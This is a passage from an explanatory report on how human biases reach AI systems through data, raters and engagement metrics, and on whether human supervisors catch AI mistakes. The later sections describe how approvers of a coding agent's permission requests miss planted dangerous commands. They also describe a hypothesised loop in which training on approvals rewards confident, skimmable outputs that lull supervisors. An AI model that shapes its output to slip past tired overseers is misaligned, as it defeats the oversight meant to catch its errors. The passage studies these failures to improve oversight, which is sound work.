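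Better evidence comes from changing the human data, which the large tests of anchoring and framing didn't do. Hu and colleagues further trained three families of older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, and both biases rose sharply, especially hostility. They then retrained the smallest model, GPT-2, on filtered versions of the tweets. When they removed every sentence that was positive about "us" or negative about "them", the biases fell to about their original level or lower. Removing only half of those sentences made little difference. So a developer who wanted to keep this bias out might have to filter very thoroughly, and would lose a lot of ordinary political speech.

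This bias is copied, and the ratings seem to have reduced it. Models with preference training showed less of both biases than their base models. Part of that drop may come from the test, because chat models gave repetitive answers to the bare phrase and needed a longer prompt. In the few models that could handle both prompts, changing the prompt alone raised some scores and lowered others. The real conversations also show that the bias persists in chatbots, though users were more hostile to "them" than the chatbots were, and some of the chatbots' hostility may have followed the users' lead.

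All of this evidence is in English. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues) presents a similar test in Mandarin that covers ten models and 240 social groups.

### When raters divide by group

Preference training can make a model less tribal only if the raters' choices don't split along group lines, and on some subjects they do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied toxicity labelling, in which people mark posts as offensive or racist so that developers can train a filter on the labels. They asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their own attitudes.

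Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57). Conservative raters were also less likely to do so (−0.44), while raters who thought hate speech does real harm were more likely to (0.53). The raters' race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59.

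In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, many of them in African American English. Conservative raters were more likely to call the posts in this dialect racist. The first finding may reflect different values, as when people disagree about whether a sarcastic complaint about government benefits is racist. But someone who calls a post racist because of its dialect has probably made a mistake. The labels don't show whether a rater had different values or made a mistake.

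Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 70% of raters belong to group A and 30% to group B, and every rater flags insults to their own group 90% of the time and equally bad insults to the other group 20% of the time. Then 69% of raters will flag an insult to A, so it is labeled offensive. An equally bad insult to B is labeled acceptable because only 41% flag it. A filter trained on these labels will block insults to A but allow equally bad insults to B, even though both groups of raters are equally biased.

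Collecting more ratings makes this worse, because the smaller group is less likely to outvote the larger one by chance. The insult to B would still be labeled "offensive" about a third of the time with five raters picked at random, but only about 3% of the time with 101.

Heavy RLHF training has an effect similar to taking a vote. If the same raters prefer, by 59% to 41%, an answer that shrugs off the insult to B over one that objects to it, a policy that began by giving each answer half the time would shrug off the insult about 95% of the time at $\beta = 8$.

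Sap and colleagues argue that averaging toxicity labels into a single verdict is inadequate, and suggest that developers model how labels vary with raters' identities and beliefs. They ran a pilot test on Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity filter. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the study didn't examine who had labelled the filter's training data, so the result only weakly suggests that the filter picked up its raters' attitudes. Other toxicity datasets may lean the opposite way, since some researchers deliberately recruited liberal raters.

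### Does a political lean come from the raters?

If raters reward their own side's opinions, a reward model trained on their ratings should score those opinions higher. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements about American political topics. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement, similar in style and length. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

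Left-leaning raters may not fully explain the preference for left-leaning statements, because it also appeared in reward models that the researchers trained only on facts and falsehoods, such as science questions and claims about Wikipedia entries. They first removed the little political content they could find. They then trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, and the preference appeared in eleven of the twelve cases. The larger models usually leaned further left.

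The lean may follow from the facts. A right-leaning statement about climate change may deny something true, and a reward model that has learnt to score true statements higher should mark it down. That explanation works less well for labour unions, where the models also scored the left-leaning view higher but much of the disagreement is about values. It also doesn't explain taxation, where the models scored the right-leaning view higher.

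The lean could have other causes. Base models may have learnt from the web that careful, factual writing tends to come from certain kinds of author, who also tend to have certain politics. Or GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasive statements for one side. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple patterns of wording could explain the lean, found that they mostly couldn't, and left the cause open.

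So a reward model's political lean, whether left or right, isn't good evidence that raters favoured their own side. A political lean also isn't the same as tribalism. To test for tribalism, researchers could show a reward model the same proposal twice and change only which party had made it. The three public models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results can't show which way 2026 systems lean.

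### Feeds that learn from what holds attention

Raters are supposed to judge quality, but most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, which doesn't require users to judge anything. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for two minutes.

A person can engage with something without being glad of it afterwards. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The host can't tell whether the guest loved them or was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which considers whether the visit is worth the time. The platform aims to make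 the user happy but can observe only how long she stays.

She looks at items one after another. After each one, the reflective self is still interested with probability $q$. While it remains interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average, compared with $W$ for whatever else she could be doing. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing, but she can't always leave. With probability $p$, each item hooks the impulsive self and she goes on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. If $T$ is the number of items she sees and $S$ is what the visit is worth to her reflective self, their expected values are

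$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit she wanted, and the second covers the part she didn't. If $S$ would be negative, she stays away altogether. Suppose that $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$:

| The feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items she sees | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
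| At the start | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

The user views nine items in both of the last two rows, so the platform can't tell the two cases apart by session length. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop scrolling, she views ten items, at which point the visit is worth nothing to her. If it goes any further, she quits. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until she deleted her account.

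Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since it may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ in this example rises from 2 towards 3 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, she is best off when she sees about six items, and the visit is then worth 6.5 instead of 5. A platform that maximises engagement would carry on until she sees about fourteen items and the visit is worth nothing. So engagement is a good guide to her benefit only up to about six items.

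### What Twitter's ranking selected

The crisps model is not about politics, so applying it to partisan hostility requires evidence. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each user and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

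The ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets ordinarily vary). Expressions of anger rose by 0.47, and by 0.75 among political tweets. The selected tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). People had chosen which accounts to follow in both cases, so those choices can't explain the difference.

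The ranking could still have been giving people what they wanted, if they wanted angrier tweets than the accounts they followed usually posted. So the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, people liked the ranking's choices very slightly better than the recent tweets, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. For political tweets, what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted, much as in the model.

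A feed built on what people say they want can be less partisan without being fairer to the other side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted to see. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. These results don't show that people are less tribal when they reflect than when they act on impulse.

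On this evidence, people endorse some of their tribalism even when they stop to think about it. They prefer a calmer feed, and also one that doesn't insult their own side. Earlier research on Facebook found the reverse for race and religion, where asking people what they wanted reduced the preference for their own group. People may be more willing to endorse loyalty to a party than to a race or religion.

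There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and half of them had been selected by an engagement-based ranking. People might welcome a civil tweet from the other side if one were available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the new feed contained much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

A ranking system can increase the supply of partisan hostility, but some people already want divisive material and find it without an algorithm's help. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step.

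### Do feeds make people more tribal?

It is unclear whether a feed that selects hostile posts changes how its readers feel after they stop reading. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, switching people from the ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on polarisation. This is the best reason to think critics exaggerate the harm.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, though, and it can still be full of hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed how many hostile posts people saw and left the rest of their feeds largely alone. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they read. A language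 model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more to other people's, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

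After a week's reading, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that American partisans took roughly three years to grow that much colder towards each other. Still, the change is small on the scale, and the true figure for the first group could be anything from about 0.2 to 4 degrees. The two effects were also oddly similar in size, given that exposure fell by 91% in the first group and rose by only 23% in the second. The estimates may be too rough to show how the effect depends on the amount of exposure. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but not measurably in the survey afterwards.

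The experiment gives fairly good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other side, at least briefly. It gives less support to the idea that engagement is the cause. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, and rearranging the feed made no significant difference to how much people shared, liked or read. But political posts in general got more engagement than other posts. A ranking that promotes political posts for this reason will also promote hostile ones, since about a third of the political posts participants saw at the start were hostile.

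Experiments that find a small effect on each reader could also miss slower changes. If angry posts reach more people, writers may learn to produce more of them, and then more will appear even in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook experiments couldn't detect this, because everyone else's feed stayed the same. Their own audit and the experiment on X couldn't detect it either. There is good evidence that one platform's ranking picked up partisan hostility from its users' behaviour, but not much evidence either way about whether it made them lastingly more hostile.

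### Rewarding agreement across groups

If engagement is a poor goal for a feed, designers could choose another. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposes building social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into the feed's objective. The experiment on X applied much the same idea. This approach requires someone to decide in advance which content is bad.

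Bridging-based ranking avoids that decision by promoting whatever people on different sides both approve of. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes two versions, which its researchers used in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The simpler one, max-min agreement, scores a statement by the group that likes it least:

$$\text{score}(s) = \min_{g} \big(\text{share of group } g \text{ that agrees with } s\big).$$

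The other version doesn't need anyone to declare a group, because it infers the sides from how people vote. It predicts person $u$'s response to statement $s$ as

$$\hat r_{us} = \mu + i_u + i_s + f_u f_s,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how readily this person agrees with things in general. The number $f_u$ places her on one side or the other of the main division among the voters, and $f_s$ is the statement's slant along the same line. If only one side likes a statement, the slant accounts for its support. What is left over, $i_s$, measures its appeal regardless of side, and the algorithm ranks statements by that.

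The earlier example with groups A and B shows how the choice of rule matters. Here raters vote on whether a post is offensive, and the third post is a threat that 60% of each group would flag. If the two sides are equally far from the middle, ranking by $i_s$ works roughly like the rule in the third column, which gives both groups equal weight.

| Post | Share of all raters who flag it | Average of the two groups | Max-min score |
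|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to A | 69% | 55% | 20% |
| Insult to B | 41% | 55% | 20% |
| Threat | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Unlike the majority vote, both bridging rules treat the two insults alike. They also rank the threat first, because both groups object to it. Bridging treats the groups more evenly, but someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough. With a cut-off of 50%, equal weighting would remove both insults, while max-min would leave both up.

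The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, which shows a user's corrective note beneath a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that people shared and liked posts much less after a note appeared. This is stronger evidence for the notes than for the rule that selects them, since notes with simple majority support might have worked as well. The rule also has a drawback, because most proposed notes never get enough agreement to appear. For feeds as a whole, *Bridging Systems* (2023) lists some basic questions as unsettled, including which benchmarks to judge bridging by and which of its signals best resist manipulation. A group of partisans could, for instance, vote like moderates for a few weeks and then use their apparent moderation to make one side's claims look widely accepted.

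A chatbot's developers could also use bridging to score answers, but only if people on both sides rate the same answers. Users who rate replies to their own prompts don't do this, so bridging wouldn't stop their ratings from rewarding sycophancy. Bridging would also do little to promote a fact that one side dislikes. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment with the gun-control figures, half of the partisans tended to miss the correct reading of the table, so a rule that required both sides to agree would often have ranked that reading low.

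## Do people who supervise AI notice its mistakes?

A person who checks an AI system's work may be able to stop its mistakes before they do harm, whatever the system picked up in training. Doctors confirm an AI's reading of a scan, and engineers approve code that AI agents have written. Keeping a human in the loop works only if she notices when the system is wrong. If she approves a mistake and developers later train on her approval, they may make that mistake more common.

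### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader's detection rate for breast cancers fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly suggested that the images were clear. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So at least part of the problem was that readers searched less, rather than seeing a cancer and then deferring to the AI.

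People can make the same mistake when the danger is clearly visible. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Automation bias differs from selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice only when it fits what they already believe.

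Attention also fades over a long watch, as Mackworth's clock test showed, and people with other work may stop watching a machine that seems dependable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people handled two flight simulator tasks while an automated system managed the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

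Rare faults are harder to catch than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they report something. Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people avoided many misses if they could change their last answer. In harder searches, though, the effect persisted even with that option.

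Radiologists may show the same pattern. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings from ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, with readings of a set of images containing many more cancers. In ordinary screening, radiologists caught a markedly smaller share of the cancers and raised markedly fewer false alarms. However, radiologists in a study aren't deciding whether to call a real patient back, and that alone could make them more willing to flag a doubtful image.

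### Can a better system leave more mistakes?

Suppose a system gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and the person checking them catches 80% of the mistakes. After her check, 2% of the outputs are still wrong. The developers then release a version that is wrong only 4% of the time. Mistakes are now so rare that she catches only 40% of them, which leaves 2.4% of the outputs wrong, more than before the system improved.

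If the system's error rate is $e$ and she catches a share $c$ of the errors, then a share $e(1-c)$ of the outputs is still wrong after she checks them. She would have to catch at least half of the better system's errors to match the old result.

Rarity alone probably wouldn't cause her to let more mistakes through. As tools became rarer in Wolfe's experiment, people missed a larger share of them but fewer in total: about 35 per 1,000 images when half of the images contained a tool, 16 when a tenth did, and 3 when a hundredth did. More mistakes would get through only if the share she misses grew faster than the mistakes became rarer. This could happen if she stops reading and approves everything, or if the developers have fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.

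Her time also looks like worse value, because she reads 12.5 outputs for each mistake she catches with the old version and 62.5 with the new one. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a paper arguing that paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. An employer who looks only at the accuracy figures may well decide that her time is better spent on other work.

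### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what a doctor does next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, apparently from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

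| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% of those 40 images correctly. If the rates in the table apply to the same 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%. Their checking therefore improved accuracy little or not at all, because they rejected about as many good suggestions as bad ones, or more.

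Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, a gap that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images might have been hard to rate anyway, so the table can't show how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused. But the choice of images would have to be very unlucky to explain a drop from 80% to 20%. It is also unclear which way the results would change in a real clinic. A commercial product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so radiologists would have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

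### A system that gets worse while doctors use it

A supervisor is also supposed to notice when a system that used to work stops working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In that last block, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also didn't match the audio.

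The participants got 81% of the first block right, which was worse than the AI alone, and only 58% of the last block, in which the AI was always wrong. They overruled it more often than not in that block, but there were only two possible answers, so anyone who had realised it was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its advice. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

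The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy that makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment. But from the second block onwards, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice straight away.

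The pattern across the four blocks differed between the groups by more than chance would usually produce. But the gap in the last block could be luck, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the experiment doesn't establish that cognitive forcing does harm. An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced but didn't eliminate over-reliance among 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

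The confidence ratings may explain why deciding first wasn't enough for the heart sounds. As the AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI, even though their judgement was no worse. Someone who has just heard that a system is 96% accurate will naturally take a disagreement with it as evidence that she is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

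A hospital could still use doctors' first answers to notice that an AI has become less reliable. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the AI's. They would disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate on 30% of recordings, and with one that is always wrong on 75%. A hospital that recorded the first answers would see a jump like that quickly, even if no individual doctor did. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice when a system has gone wrong. The experiment's simple design also limits its findings, because reliability fell fast and always in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was at its worst.

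### More work than people can review

Doctors in these experiments could spend as long as they wanted on each recording, but engineers who review AI-written code often don't have that much time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. The researchers studied 196,212 of them by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

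The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
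| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the human review that disappeared had included comments. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many requests without comment.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment can still have read it carefully, and there was no obvious fall in quality. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and in the weeks after merging AI-written code, engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Reviewers didn't simply approve AI-written code either. Allowing for size, AI-written requests received about 9% more comments than other requests from the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the problems that people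 no longer did, or perhaps the comments people stopped making had mostly been about style. He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI.

The pattern in open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

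Some companies have concluded that human code review isn't worth keeping. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that one firm, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies insist that a person must stay accountable for every change.

### Approving an agent's requests

Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before they delete a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. We can't infer much about how carefully users check requests from this figure alone, because if 99% of the requests were harmless, an attentive user would approve 99% of them.

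Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People stopped 6 of the 116 that the check missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

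Anthropic sells this agent and published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers also knew that the code wasn't theirs, and engineers who risked wiping their own company's database would presumably be more careful. But Anthropic's other data suggest that many users aren't. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either skipped permission requests altogether or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

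### Does supervising AI make people worse at it?

Fatigue from a session ends with the session, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI can harm the supervisor for longer. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet she needs that practice most when something unusual goes wrong and she has to take over.

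Supervising an agent is harder than checking a single prediction. The supervisor has to judge a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations while doing her own work, and the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. So she relies on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time she does less of the work herself and becomes less able to tell whether the agent has done it well.

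There is less evidence for lasting damage than for tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but connectivity is far from a direct measure of whether they could catch an agent's mistakes. The study most directly relevant to professional skill is a 2025 paper on colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

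The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without the AI. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5.

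We would expect this result if the doctors had come to depend on the AI. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and critics pointed to other changes. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Knowable Magazine mentions an analysis of 43 trials in which AI help led doctors to find more polyps, so a drop even with the AI suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. Skill loss may still explain part of the decline. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI for several months, then compare how well all the doctors perform without it.

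Some evidence also suggests that the way a system gives help affects how well people notice its mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think. That reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong guidance.

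Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn how they behave. The first reason seems right. But if the changes mean that agents make fewer serious mistakes each year, supervisors may not need to be as good as they once were. That depends on whether mistakes fall faster than checking does, as in the example with the 10% and 4% error rates.

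### When approvals become training data

In the examples so far, each missed mistake affected only one patient or one piece of code. The effects can spread if developers treat approval as evidence that an agent did well. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests overall. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous requests, and about 95% late in a session. These figures come from different groups, but if they held for the same people, developers could learn almost nothing from a tired user's approval about whether a command was dangerous.

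Worse, training on these approvals could reward whatever makes people approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a system trained this way might produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor less careful, and that supervisor's approvals would then reinforce the pattern. This is another form of rewarded bias, in which the bias is haste rather than a preference for flattery. Each step is plausible, given what hurried raters do, but they don't report a case in which the whole loop has occurred.

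Their proposed remedies include regular breaks, practice without the AI, and choosing approvers who don't benefit from the approval. They also recommend making people record their own view first, which didn't help the heart-sound participants. Planting known errors seems more promising. It measures whether supervisors are paying attention, as Anthropic's swapped commands did, and it makes errors less rare. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or supervisors will only learn to spot the planted ones.

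### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Experience with the particular task can help a great deal. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with an AI and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced doctors called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The group was small, and ignoring a false alarm may be easier than finding an aneurysm the AI missed. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists also did better than their juniors, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

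People also seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code's users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections must be about the user's preferences rather than the agent's mistakes, but they mean that people are reading the plans. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does.

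Whether people notice an AI's mistakes also depends on how easily they can check its answers. Spatola mentions an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task yourself and people have a good reason to scrutinise the output. People will mostly skip an explanation that takes longer to check than the problem takes to solve.

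People supervising AI can do better than people working alone, even with automation bias. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, published by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for the usual method of two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. The results don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, but a good enough system can leave patients better off even if its supervisors miss a fair number of its errors. Experiments that plant a lot of errors can therefore make supervised AI look worse than it is in practice.

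### What European law asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many in hiring and medicine. It mainly governs how developers design these systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that Article 26(2) requires the organisation using a system to put qualified people in charge of supervising it.

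These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that entered into force in July. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

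Hallsworth complains that the Act doesn't address whether supervisors will have the necessary skills, attention or motivation. He overstates the point about skills, which Article 26(2) covers, but he is right about attention and motivation. A commentary from Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* programme lists four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The two articles cover all of these except time. Neither requires anyone to measure how many mistakes supervisors catch, and knowing about automation bias probably isn't enough to prevent it.

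Agents will put more strain on these rules than diagnostic tools do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents work at superhuman speed, that an emergency stop may come too late if an action is irreversible, and that close supervision can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of having an agent. An organisation could then be tempted to keep a supervisor mainly for show. The Straits Times article cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for such a supervisor, a "moral crumple zone". The supervisor takes the blame for a system they had little chance of controlling, just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash.

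## Do people follow or overrule AI advice for the wrong reasons?

A supervisor can read every AI recommendation carefully and still treat people unequally. Suppose a benefits officer sees two fraud alerts from an AI system, both based on the same weak evidence. She dismisses the one about a man who reminds her of her neighbours and investigates the one about an immigrant. This is selective adherence, because she followed the system only when its advice fitted a stereotype. Guidance about fatigue or automation bias wouldn't help, because she was paying attention both times. Her employer wants her to use discretion, so neither decision looks odd by itself.

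### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on selective adherence, which were run in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people read about teachers and saw a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. But their test was narrower than the mammography experiments, because comparing the two kinds of adviser can't show whether people rely too much on both.

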